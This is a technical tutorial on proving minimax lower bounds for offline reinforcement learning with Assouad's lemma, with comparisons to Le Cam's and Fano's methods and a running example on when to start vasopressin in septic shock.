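# Proving minimax lower bounds for learning from fixed datasets with Assouad's lemma

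## What a limit on learning from a fixed dataset means

Offline learning, also known as offline or batch reinforcement learning, is the problem of finding a good rule for making decisions from a fixed dataset of past situations, the actions someone took in them, and the outcomes. The learner cannot try an action to see what follows. A minimax lower bound for this problem is a theorem stating that, for every algorithm given a dataset of a certain size, there is some problem on which it falls short of the best rule by at least a certain amount. One standard tool for proving such theorems is Assouad's lemma, a result from statistics that breaks a large learning problem into many small questions with two possible answers.

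Medicine is a typical example. Doctors give patients in septic shock norepinephrine to raise their blood pressure and may add a second drug, vasopressin, but no randomised trial has identified the best time to start it. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, learned a rule for starting vasopressin from the hospital records of 3,608 patients in California. Each hour of a patient's stay was treated as a decision about whether or not to start the drug. An algorithm cannot be allowed to experiment on such patients, and *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* cites safety and ethics as the reason medical work of this kind often relies on historical data.

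The learned rule called for vasopressin in 87% of 10,217 other patients, whereas clinicians had started it in 31%. Kalimouttou and colleagues found lower mortality where treatment agreed with the rule, but they did not test it on new patients. Among 628 California patients held back for checking, the 95% interval for the rule's advantage in total reward ran from −48 to 129. A lower bound can help show whether a better algorithm could have guaranteed more from the same number of records.

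### Policies, values and one-step problems

A state $s$ describes the current situation, and a policy is a rule that assigns each state an action $a$ or a probability distribution over actions. The behaviour policy is the rule that chose the actions in the dataset. In the hospital, it is the combined habits of the clinicians. The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ holds $n$ records, each with a state, an action and an outcome, which consists of a numerical reward and, where the problem continues, the next state.

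Theory usually treats the records as independent draws. A state and action are drawn from a data distribution $\mu(s,a)$, and the environment then generates the outcome. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) calls independence a simplification, because successive records from one patient depend on each other. The model also assumes that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome, which hospital records do not guarantee. Dropping this assumption only enlarges the set of problems an algorithm must handle, so a lower bound proved under it still holds.

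The simplest problem of this kind is the bandit, which has one state and several actions, each with an unknown mean reward $r(a)$. In a contextual bandit a state first arrives from a distribution $\rho$, the policy picks an action, a reward follows, and the episode is over. The value of a policy is its expected reward,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[r(s,\pi(s))\big],$$

and the suboptimality of a learned policy $\hat\pi$ is $J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. If 65 patients in 100 recover with a drug and 60 without it, a learned policy that withholds the drug has suboptimality 0.05.

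### Decisions over time

Each hour's choice about vasopressin changes the patient's condition at the next hour, so the problem has more than one step. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards $r(s,a)$ and transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$. The next state depends only on the current state and action. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions of this model.

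In the discounted version the process runs forever and later rewards count for less:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is also called the effective horizon. Kalimouttou and colleagues set $\gamma=0.99$ with hourly steps, so their effective horizon was 100 hours, and a reward 69 hours away counted for half as much as an immediate one. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians reading such studies, explains that a discount factor near 1 gives weight to distant outcomes such as death, while one near 0 favours quick physiological improvement.

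In the finite-horizon version, an episode lasts exactly $H$ steps, there is no discounting, and rewards and transition probabilities may change from step to step. The value is the expected sum of the $H$ rewards. Setting $\gamma=0$ in the discounted version or $H=1$ in the finite-horizon version gives the contextual bandit.

### Occupancy and coverage

Two policies that differ in one early decision can lead to quite different states later on. The occupancy of a policy keeps track of this. It is the distribution of the states and actions that the policy visits, with later visits discounted like the rewards:

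$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With a finite horizon, each step $h$ has its own occupancy, which is the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at that step.

A dataset is useful to the extent that it contains what the best policy would do. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measured this with a concentrability coefficient,

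$$C^*=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

The coverage coefficient equals 1 when the data distribution matches the best policy's occupancy. It grows as coverage gets worse, and it is infinite if the best policy needs an action that never occurs in the data. Earlier analyses often required good coverage of every policy, which is a much stronger condition.

For a bandit the formula reduces to $C^*=1/\mu(a^*)$, where $a^*$ is the best action. About 25% of the 3,608 patients in the vasopressin study received the drug. In a simplified version of the problem, there is one decision per patient, whether to give the drug, and the right choice is the same for everybody. Then $C^*=1/0.25=4$ if giving the drug is right, and $C^*=1/0.75\approx1.33$ if withholding it is right. The same records cover the best action three times as well in the second case as in the first, and nobody knows beforehand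 which case holds.

When there are several states, $C^*$ is the largest of their ratios. Suppose half the patients are severely ill and half mildly ill, and doctors give the drug to 50% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. If the drug is best for both groups, the ratio is $0.5/0.25=2$ for the severe cases and $0.5/0.05=10$ for the mild ones, so $C^*=10$. If the drug is best only for the severe cases, the ratio for the mild ones falls to $0.5/0.45\approx1.1$, so $C^*=2$.

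### The minimax risk

An instance is one fully specified decision problem together with the distribution of its dataset. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be a class of instances, for example all bandits with $1/\mu(a^*)\le C^*$ for some given $C^*$. The minimax risk of the class is

$$\inf_{\mathrm{Alg}}\ \sup_{I\in\mathcal{I}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}\sim I}\big[J_I(\pi^*_I)-J_I(\mathrm{Alg}(\mathcal{D}))\big].$$

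The expression is easiest to read from the inside out. The expectation averages over all the datasets that the instance might have produced, so a single lucky sample can't make an algorithm look good. The supremum then takes the instance on which the algorithm does worst. Without the supremum, the question would be trivial, because an algorithm that ignores the data and always recommends vasopressin has zero suboptimality wherever vasopressin is the right choice. The infimum runs over all algorithms, meaning all ways of turning a dataset into a policy, with no limit on computing time. Because the supremum is inside the infimum, the same algorithm is evaluated on every instance in the class. It may use knowledge of the class, but it isn't told which instance produced the data.

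A lower bound on this quantity is therefore a claim about the class, and it does not imply that a particular hospital's problem is one of the hard members.

Such bounds usually come as rates in $n$. Suppose the minimax risk is at least $c\sqrt{C^*/n}$, the form that Rashidinejad and colleagues proved for bandits with $C^*\ge2$ while the expression is small, with $c$ a fixed constant. To guarantee a suboptimality of at most $\varepsilon$, any algorithm then needs

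$$n\ \ge\ c^2\,\frac{C^*}{\varepsilon^2}$$

records. With $C^*=4$ this is $1{,}600\,c^2$ for $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $40{,}000\,c^2$ for $\varepsilon=0.01$. Five times the accuracy costs 25 times the data. Had the risk fallen as $1/n$ instead, it would have cost only five times the data.

An upper bound is a guarantee for one algorithm. It matches the lower bound when both depend in the same way on $n$, $C^*$, the number of states and the horizon, up to constants and, by convention, logarithmic factors. Once they match, no new algorithm can improve the worst case by more than those factors, and further improvement requires more data, better coverage or stronger assumptions about the problem. Until they match, we can't tell whether the algorithm uses more data than necessary or the lower bound is too weak. For discounted MDPs with moderate coverage, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) obtained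 upper and lower bounds that differed by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the number of records, which is 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$. According to Chen and colleagues, the limits for MDPs with finitely many states and actions were settled only very recently, and not yet for every model.

### Pessimism

The algorithms that attain these bounds mostly rely on pessimism. In a bandit, this means choosing the action with the highest lower confidence bound, which is its average reward in the data minus a penalty that shrinks as the action's count grows. Choosing by the average alone can fail badly. Chen and colleagues give an example with two actions whose mean rewards are 1 and 0, plus standard normal noise. The good action appears $n-1$ times in the data and the bad one once. The bad action's single reward is high by luck often enough that the expected suboptimality stays above 0.075 however large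 $n$ becomes. With 1,000 records and 95% confidence, their penalty is about 3.2 for the bad action and 0.1 for the good one, which makes choosing the bad action very unlikely.

The reason this works takes one line, which Jiang and Xie set out. Write $L(a)$ for the lower confidence bound of action $a$ and $\hat a$ for the action with the highest one. As long as the bounds are valid, $r(\hat a)\ge L(\hat a)\ge L(a^*)$, and so

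$$r(a^*)-r(\hat a)\ \le\ r(a^*)-L(a^*).$$

The loss depends only on how uncertain the data leave the best action. That action appears at least about $n/C^*$ times, so the uncertainty is roughly $\sqrt{C^*/n}$. This is why the right coverage coefficient measures only how well the data cover the best policy.

### Two ways to compare distributions

Lower bounds come from instances that an algorithm cannot tell apart, so their proofs need a measure of how different two datasets look. The total variation distance (TV) between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference in the probability they give to the same event:

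$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

For a single toss, the total variation distance (TV) between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 is 0.1. If someone picks one of the two coins at random and tosses it once, the best possible guess about which coin it was is wrong with probability $(1-\mathrm{TV})/2=0.45$, only slightly better than the 0.5 for a blind guess.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio,

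$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\Big].$$

With the biased coin as $P$ and the fair coin as $Q$, the KL divergence is $0.6\log1.2+0.4\log0.8\approx0.0201$. KL is not symmetric, and it is infinite if an outcome has positive probability under $P$ but zero probability under $Q$. Its advantage over TV is that it adds up over independent records. Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, bounds TV, and therefore testing errors, in terms of KL. Here it gives an upper bound of 0.1003 on TV, whose true value is 0.1.

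Reducing the coin's bias from 0.6 to 0.55 cuts its KL divergence from a fair coin to about 0.0050. Halving the difference leaves about a quarter of the information per toss, so detecting it takes about four times as many tosses. The $\varepsilon^2$ in the sample sizes above arises for the same reason.

### The order of a proof

A proof first defines a class by specifying which decision problems it contains, the range of the rewards, and how large $C^*$ may be. It then constructs a family of hard instances within that class. A few instances are enough, because the worst case over the whole class is at least as bad as the worst case over any part of it. The instances are nearly alike but differ in which actions are best. The third step bounds the information in the data, usually by computing the KL divergence between the distributions of the datasets that two instances generate.

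The next step in the proof is to choose the gap $\Delta$, the size of the hidden difference in rewards or transitions. A large gap increases the loss from each mistake, but it also makes mistakes easy to avoid because the algorithm can identify the better action from the data. With a tiny gap, the algorithm will often choose wrongly but lose very little. The strongest bound comes from a gap just small enough that the algorithm still can't reliably identify the better action from $n$ records, so the gap shrinks as $n$ grows.

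The remaining step is to check that the family, with this gap, still lies in the class. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) uses MDPs with two absorbing states, which the process never leaves once it enters them, as hard instances. The behaviour policy is uniform over $C$ actions, where $C$ is the smaller of $C^*$ rounded down and the number of actions. This choice controls the coverage. The gap must also be smaller than a base transition probability $p$.

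Coverage is easy to get wrong here because the best action changes from one member of the family to another, while the limit on $C^*$ applies to all of them. In a bandit with two candidates for the best action and one behaviour policy shared by every member, that policy must take each candidate with probability at least $1/C^*$, which is impossible if $C^*$ is below 2. When $C^*$ is below 2, the behaviour policy takes the best action more than half the time, so an algorithm can pick the most frequent action in the data, and the $\sqrt{C^*/n}$ bound no longer holds.

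## Reducing policy learning to many two-way tests

A family of nearly identical instances makes learning hard only if mistaking one instance for another lowers the value of the learned policy. A lower-bound proof therefore needs a step that derives a loss of policy value from the closeness of two dataset distributions. For two instances, this step is Le Cam's method. Assouad's lemma applies the same step along every edge of a hypercube of instances and adds up the results.

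### One test between two instances

Take two instances whose datasets have distributions $P$ and $Q$, with densities $p$ and $q$. An algorithm receives a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and returns a policy. Let $f(\mathcal{D})$ be the suboptimality of that policy on the first instance and $g(\mathcal{D})$ its suboptimality on the second. Suppose that no policy does well on both, so that the two suboptimalities of any policy add up to at least some $\beta>0$. Then

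$$\mathbb{E}_P f+\mathbb{E}_Q g=\int (pf+qg)\ \ge\ \int\min(p,q)\,(f+g)\ \ge\ \beta\int\min(p,q)=\beta\,\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\big).$$

The last equality holds because the overlap of two densities and their total variation distance sum to one, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) shows in its appendix. For the two coins compared earlier, one fair and one landing heads with probability 0.6, the overlap is $0.5+0.4=0.9$. The larger of two expectations is at least half their sum, so the expected suboptimality is at least $(\beta/2)(1-\mathrm{TV})$ on one of the two instances.

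Suppose a drug raises every patient's chance of recovery by 5 percentage points in one instance and lowers it by 5 percentage points in the other. Any recommendation loses 0.05 on one of the instances, so $\beta=0.05$. If the total variation distance between the two dataset distributions is 0.5, every algorithm has an expected loss of at least 0.0125 on one of the instances.

This treats learning as a single yes-or-no question. If the right treatment differs between 100 types of patient, an algorithm has 100 separate chances to go wrong, and each type has only a fraction of the records.

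### The lemma

Let $\theta=(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m)$ be a vector of $m$ signs, each $+1$ or $-1$. The $2^m$ possible vectors are the corners of a hypercube. Each corner stands for one instance, with value function $J_\theta$, best policy $\pi^*_\theta$ and dataset distribution $P_\theta$. Two corners are neighbours if they differ in exactly one coordinate.

The lemma has two conditions. First, the suboptimality of every policy $\pi$ on every instance is at least a sum of $m$ nonnegative local losses:

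$$J_\theta(\pi^*_\theta)-J_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ \sum_{j=1}^m \ell_j(\pi,\theta).$$

Second, if $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are neighbours that differ in coordinate $j$, then for every policy

$$\ell_j(\pi,\theta)+\ell_j(\pi,\theta')\ \ge\ \beta.$$

Under these conditions, every algorithm that turns a dataset into a policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[J_\theta(\pi^*_\theta)-J_\theta(\hat\pi)\big]\ \ge\ \frac{m\beta}{2}\Big(1-\max_{\theta,\theta'\ \text{neighbours}}\mathrm{TV}(P_\theta,P_{\theta'})\Big).$$

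Suppose there are 100 equally common types of patient and the recovery rate without the drug is known. The drug changes that rate by $+\Delta$ for type $j$ if $\theta_j=+1$ and by $-\Delta$ if $\theta_j=-1$. A wrong choice for one type lowers overall value by $\Delta/100$. If two vectors $\theta$ differ only in $\theta_j$, any choice for type $j$ is wrong under one of them, so $\beta=\Delta/100$ and the lower bound is $(\Delta/2)(1-\mathrm{TV})$.

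The number of types cancels out of this expression, but it still affects the bound because it determines how many records each type has. With 100 types, each has only about $n/100$ records, and the smallest gap detectable from that many records is ten times as large as the smallest gap detectable from $n$. The proof can therefore use a $\Delta$ ten times as large as in a problem with one type, which makes the bound ten times as large too.

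Patrice Assouad published the lemma in 1983 in a French note on estimation. Yu (1997), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam*, worked out how it relates to the two other standard methods. Many papers now quote the version in Alexandre Tsybakov's 2009 textbook, where the task is to estimate $\theta$ itself and the loss is the Hamming distance, the number of wrong coordinates. As *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) quotes it, the expected distance is at least $m/2$ times the smallest sum of the two error probabilities that any test between neighbours can achieve. That sum equals $1-\mathrm{TV}$.

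A newer textbook by Yury Polyanskiy and Yihong Wu (2025) gives a version of the lemma for general estimation losses. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) use it in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* for decision problems whose transitions change adversarially. In this version, the loss needs to satisfy the triangle inequality only up to a factor $\alpha$, which is 2 for squared error. If any two corners at Hamming distance $h$ are at least $\beta h$ apart, the bound is $\frac{m\beta}{4\alpha}(1-\mathrm{TV})$. Published versions disagree because of such constants. For example, *Statistical Guarantees for Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning* (2026) traces a factor of 1/2 between two of them to the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, which also satisfies the triangle inequality only with $\alpha=2$. Policy suboptimality compares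 a policy with an instance, so it is not a distance, and the condition that local losses on neighbours add up to $\beta$ replaces the triangle inequality.

### The proof

The worst corner is at least as bad as the average corner, so

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[J_\theta(\pi^*_\theta)-J_\theta(\hat\pi)\big]\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2^m}\sum_\theta\sum_{j=1}^m\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\ell_j(\hat\pi,\theta)\big].$$

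Next, exchange the two sums and fix a coordinate $j$. Flipping $\theta_j$ matches each corner with one neighbour, which divides the $2^m$ corners into $2^{m-1}$ pairs. For each pair, the two-instance argument with $f=\ell_j(\hat\pi,\theta)$ and $g=\ell_j(\hat\pi,\theta')$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\ell_j(\hat\pi,\theta)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\theta'}\big[\ell_j(\hat\pi,\theta')\big]\ \ge\ \beta\,\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(P_\theta,P_{\theta'})\big).$$

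Replace each TV by the largest one over all neighbours. There are $m$ coordinates with $2^{m-1}$ pairs each, so the total is

$$\frac{1}{2^m}\cdot m\cdot 2^{m-1}\cdot\beta\,(1-\max\mathrm{TV})=\frac{m\beta}{2}(1-\max\mathrm{TV}),$$

which completes the proof. On an ordinary cube, with $m=3$, the pairs are the 12 edges, and $12/8=3/2$ is the factor $m/2$.

The proof covers algorithms that decide the coordinates jointly, for example by pooling records from different types of patient, and algorithms that randomize. It holds even if the algorithm is given the whole family of instances and the fact that the true corner was drawn uniformly at random, because the argument bounds the average over corners. Each test compares two neighbours that differ in one sign, so it is as easy as possible for the algorithm, which is in effect given everything about the instance except that sign. *Semiparametric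 Efficiency in Sequential Experiments* (2026) instead tests each sign with the others left unknown, so it compares mixtures of instances.

Local questions often differ in importance because some types of patient are more common than others. The same proof then works with a separate $\beta_j$ for each coordinate and gives the lower bound $\frac12\sum_j\beta_j(1-\max\mathrm{TV})$. Koch, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Weak Signals*, prove a weighted version to study experiments at Netflix, where each group of users needs its own decision about whether to receive a product change.

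### From total variation to KL divergence

Because KL divergence adds up over records, proofs usually bound the overlap $1-\mathrm{TV}$ from below in terms of KL. Pinsker's inequality, rearranged, gives

$$1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\ \ge\ 1-\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)/2},$$

and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives

$$1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}.$$

Rogers (2018), in *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds*, proves the second one in a few lines. The product of $\min(p,q)$ and $\max(p,q)$ is $pq$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

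$$\Big(\int\sqrt{pq}\Big)^2\ \le\ \int\min(p,q)\int\max(p,q)\ \le\ 2\int\min(p,q).$$

The last step uses $\max(p,q)\le p+q$. Jensen's inequality, applied to the logarithm, gives

$$2\log\int\sqrt{pq}=2\log\mathbb{E}_P\sqrt{q/p}\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_P\log\frac{q}{p}=-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q),$$

and combining the two lines yields the inequality. The integral of $\max(p,q)$ is exactly $1+\mathrm{TV}$. Keeping that value in place of 2 leads to the sharper form $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$.

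| KL between neighbours | Pinsker: $1-\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ | Bretagnolle–Huber: $\frac12e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$ | Sharper form: $1-\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.750 | 0.441 | 0.657 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.303 | 0.373 |
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.184 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.068 | 0.070 |
| 4 | no information | 0.009 | 0.009 |

Pinsker's inequality gives a tighter bound than the usual Bretagnolle–Huber form up to a KL divergence of about 1.626, the crossing point that *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026) computes numerically. Pinsker's bound becomes trivial once the divergence reaches 2. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) improves the constant 1/2 in the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality to $e^{-1/e}\approx0.69$, which lowers the crossing point to about 1.34.

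In a typical application of Assouad's lemma, we can choose a gap small enough to keep the KL divergence between neighbours below 1, and Pinsker's inequality then gives the better constant. For example, *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) keeps the divergence at 1/8 or below, so any estimate of the sign vector gets at least $\frac{m}{2}\cdot\frac34=\frac{3m}{8}$ coordinates wrong on average at the worst corner. Since total variation is symmetric, we can use $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ or $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, whichever is smaller or easier to bound. For a logged dataset, both divergences depend on how often the behaviour policy took the actions whose outcomes differ under $P$ and $Q$.

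The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is needed when the allowed failure probability $\delta$ is very small. Rogers derives from it that a test with both error probabilities at most $\delta$ needs

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\log(1/(8\delta))}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

records, where KL is the divergence for one record. At $\delta=0.001$ the numerator is 4.8, and it keeps growing as $\delta$ shrinks. The same argument with Pinsker's inequality has the numerator $2(1-2\delta)^2$, which never exceeds 2, so it can't show that greater certainty requires more data.

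The problem that Koch and colleagues study shows how much replacing TV weakens the lower bound. For each group of users, the data reduce to one normally distributed estimate of the effect, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the true effects are $+t$ or $-t$, neighbours have $\mathrm{TV}=2\Phi(t/\sigma)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, and the weighted lemma gives a lower bound of $t\,\Phi(-t/\sigma)$. At $t\approx0.75\sigma$ this is $0.170\sigma$. Koch and colleagues show that, if the class allows effects this large, treating a group whenever its estimate is positive has exactly this worst-case loss, so the lemma's bound is tight. Using Pinsker's inequality instead of the exact TV, and choosing the best $t$ again, lowers the bound to $0.125\sigma$, and using Bretagnolle–Huber lowers it to $0.076\sigma$. Both bounds still have the right dependence on $\sigma$.

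### Randomised policies and extra actions

A learned policy may randomize, for example by giving the drug to patients of type $j$ with probability 0.7. Such a policy is neither right nor wrong about $\theta_j$, but the lemma still applies to it directly. If the policy gives the drug to type $j$ with probability $x$, its local loss is $(1-x)\Delta/m$ when the drug helps and $x\Delta/m$ when it harms. These losses sum to $\Delta/m$ for every $x$, so $\beta$ is the same as for deterministic policies.

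The alternative is to round the policy to a sign vector first, setting $\hat\theta_j$ to the more likely of the two choices for each type, and then apply the textbook lemma for Hamming distance. If $\hat\theta_j$ is wrong, the policy takes the right action with probability at most 1/2, which guarantees a loss of only $\Delta/(2m)$. Rounding therefore halves the lower bound on the loss. When the loss falls as $1/\sqrt n$, rounding also cuts the lower bound on the number of records needed for a given accuracy by a factor of four.

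In Bahrami and colleagues' MDPs, choosing the wrong one of two candidate actions loses at least $32\varepsilon$ from the state where the choice arises. Rounding halves this lower bound to $16\varepsilon$ but doesn't change the rate.

The condition on $\beta$ must also hold for policies that use neither candidate action. Suppose doctors have a second drug that is known to raise recovery by $0.9\Delta$ for every type. Recommending it loses $0.1\Delta$ where the first drug helps and nothing where the first drug harms, so $\beta$ falls to a tenth of its former value. An algorithm can then recommend the second drug without determining whether the first one helps. Bahrami and colleagues rule this out by making every other action always lead to a state with no reward. In problems with several optimal actions, one policy may be optimal on both neighbours, and then $\beta=0$.

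### The same cube with Le Cam's and Fano's methods

We can compare the three methods on the example with 100 types of patient. Let $\Delta$ be the gap at which the KL divergence between neighbours is 0.5. The divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, and it adds up over the coordinates in which two corners differ because each record concerns only one type. Assouad's lemma with Pinsker's inequality then gives a lower bound of $(\Delta/2)(1-0.5)=0.25\Delta$.

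Le Cam's method on two neighbours leads to the same testing problem, but a mistake affects only one type and results in a loss of $\Delta/100$. The bound is $0.0025\Delta$, 100 times smaller than the one from Assouad's lemma.

Comparing two opposite corners, such as the instance where the drug helps everyone and the one where it harms everyone, gives a better bound because a mistake loses the full gap. But the dataset holds 100 pieces of evidence on the same question, so the KL divergence at gap $\Delta$ is 50. Reducing it to 0.5 requires shrinking the gap to $\Delta/10$, which gives a bound of $0.025\Delta$. In general, this choice loses a factor of $\sqrt m$.

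Fano's method, which comes from the information theorist Robert Fano, uses many instances at once and asks the algorithm to identify the true one. Let $P_0,\dots,P_M$ be the distributions of the dataset under $M+1$ candidate instances. In the form that Chen and colleagues use, Fano's lemma implies that every test has an average error probability of at least

$$1-\frac{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}+\log 2}{\log M},$$

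where $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence from the reference distribution $P_0$. With more candidates, the data must contain more information to single out the right one.

The candidates should be numerous but far apart. If all $2^{100}$ corners were candidates, a test could fail by confusing neighbours, which does almost no harm. A greedy procedure builds a suitable set, called a Gilbert–Varshamov packing. It picks any corner, removes all corners that differ from it in 24 coordinates or fewer, and repeats with those that remain until none are left. Each step removes at most $1.15\times10^{23}$ of the $1.27\times10^{30}$ corners, so the set of picked corners has at least 11 million members, any two of which differ in at least 25 coordinates.

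Policy learning on this set reduces to identifying the true member. On each coordinate where two members differ, any policy's local losses on the two members add up to 1/100 of the gap, so its total losses on them add up to at least a quarter of the gap. The guess for the true member is the one on which the learned policy has the smallest loss. If this guess is wrong, the policy's loss on the true member is at least an eighth of the gap.

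Two members drawn at random from the set differ in at most 50 coordinates on average, because they differ in any given coordinate with probability at most 1/2. At least one member therefore has an average distance of 50 or less to the whole set and can serve as the reference for the divergence. If the gap is $0.45\Delta$, neighbours have a KL divergence of 0.1 and $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is at most 5. The logarithm of 11 million is 16.2, so the error probability is at least $1-5.7/16.2\approx0.65$. The resulting bound is $0.65\times0.45\Delta/8\approx0.036\Delta$.

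| Method | Lower bound, $m=100$ | Factor lost against Assouad, $m=100$ | Factor lost, $m=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assouad | $0.25\Delta$ | 1 | 1 |
| Le Cam, two neighbours | $0.0025\Delta$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| Le Cam, opposite corners | $0.025\Delta$ | 10 | 100 |
| Fano, Gilbert–Varshamov packing | $0.036\Delta$ | about 7 | about 7 |

At $m=100$, Fano's method is barely better than the test between opposite corners, but its loss stays constant as $m$ grows, so it gives the right rate. Because the risk falls as $1/\sqrt n$, a factor of 10 in the loss corresponds to a factor of 100 in the number of records.

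The packing loses its advantage over opposite corners under another bound for many candidates that Chen and colleagues give, which is based on Pinsker's inequality. They warn that this bound generally loses a factor of $\log M$. On the packing, it requires $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ to stay below 2, however many members the set has.

### Estimating a single number

A hypercube does not help to show that the value of the best policy, a single number, is hard to estimate. In the example with 100 types, this value exceeds the value of treating nobody by $\Delta/100$ for each type that the drug helps. Guessing that the difference is $\Delta/2$, without looking at the data, gives an error of only about $0.04\Delta$ on average over all corners, because the number of types that benefit is usually close to 50.

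This limits the bound that any application of the lemma can give. If the estimation error split into 100 local losses that added up to $\beta$ on neighbours, the error of every guess, averaged over the corners, would be at least $100\beta/2=50\beta$. Hence $50\beta\le0.04\Delta$, and with $\mathrm{TV}=0.5$ the lemma gives at most $0.02\Delta$. Le Cam's method gives $0.025\Delta$ from a single test between opposite corners. Errors about individual types cancel in the total, but the losses from treating different types wrongly always add up.

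For the mean of a normal distribution, two instances are enough to find the right rate. Rogers shows that no estimator has a worst-case mean squared error below $\sigma^2/(8en)$, and the sample average achieves $\sigma^2/n$, which is about 22 times as large.

Koch and colleagues found a setting where the best policy's value can be estimated even though no rule reliably learns the policy itself. In this setting, the number of user groups $K$ grows while the information about each group stays fixed. No rule's worst-case loss from wrong treatments goes to zero, but estimates of the best policy's value become more and more accurate if the noise levels are known. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to $\log\log K/\log K$, which falls only from 0.28 to 0.19 as $K$ grows from a thousand to a million. Proving that this rate is the best possible requires tests between mixtures of instances.

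### From an expected loss to a probability

Assouad's lemma bounds an expectation, but many results on offline learning take the form of a guarantee that the suboptimality is at most $\varepsilon$ with high probability. A high expected loss could in principle come from rare disasters, with a good policy the rest of the time. An upper limit on the loss excludes this. If the loss $L$ is never more than $B$ and its expectation is $E$, then

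$$E\ \le\ \varepsilon\,\Pr(L\le\varepsilon)+B\,\Pr(L>\varepsilon)=\varepsilon+(B-\varepsilon)\Pr(L>\varepsilon),$$

and therefore, for $\varepsilon<B$,

$$\Pr(L>\varepsilon)\ \ge\ \frac{E-\varepsilon}{B-\varepsilon}.$$

In the example with 100 types, the loss is at most $\Delta$, and its expectation on the worst instance is at least $\Delta/4$. With $\varepsilon=\Delta/8$, every algorithm therefore loses more than $\Delta/8$ on that instance with probability at least $1/7$.

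The result is weak if the limit $B$ on the loss is too loose. In an MDP with an effective horizon of 100, a careless proof might use $B=100$. If the expected loss is 0.1 and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the proof then shows only that the loss exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at least about 0.0005, which is too small to be useful. $B$ should instead be based on the losses possible within the hard family.

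Rounding the policy to a sign vector solves this problem, because a sign vector can have at most $m$ wrong coordinates, however bad the policy's actions are. Bahrami and colleagues do this, and conclude from an expected $3m/8$ wrong coordinates that at least $m/8$ are wrong with probability at least 1/4. The sharper formula above would give 2/7. In their MDPs, $m/8$ wrong coordinates imply a suboptimality of at least $2\varepsilon$.

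This conversion yields a constant probability such as 1/7, so it cannot show how the required number of records grows as the allowed failure probability goes to zero. To show that, the proof needs a separate test with the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality.

### Losses that do not split

The first condition of the lemma is easy to violate without noticing. Suppose a treatment plan has 100 steps and works only if every step is right, so that the loss is $\Delta$ if any step is wrong and zero otherwise. No plan is right on both of two neighbouring instances, so any plan's total losses on the two add up to at least $\Delta$. Setting $\beta=\Delta$ and $\mathrm{TV}=0.5$ then gives a lower bound of $25\Delta$, even though the loss cannot exceed $\Delta$. The bound is wrong because it uses the whole loss as the local loss of every coordinate, which counts it 100 times.

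Setting each local loss to a hundredth of the total gives a valid but weak lower bound of $\Delta/4$. If the data on different steps are independent and the true corner is uniformly random, an algorithm gets each sign right with probability at most 3/4, and all 100 with probability at most $0.75^{100}\approx3\times10^{-13}$, so its expected loss is almost $\Delta$. For this kind of loss, it is better to bound the probability of identifying the whole vector, as Fano's method does.

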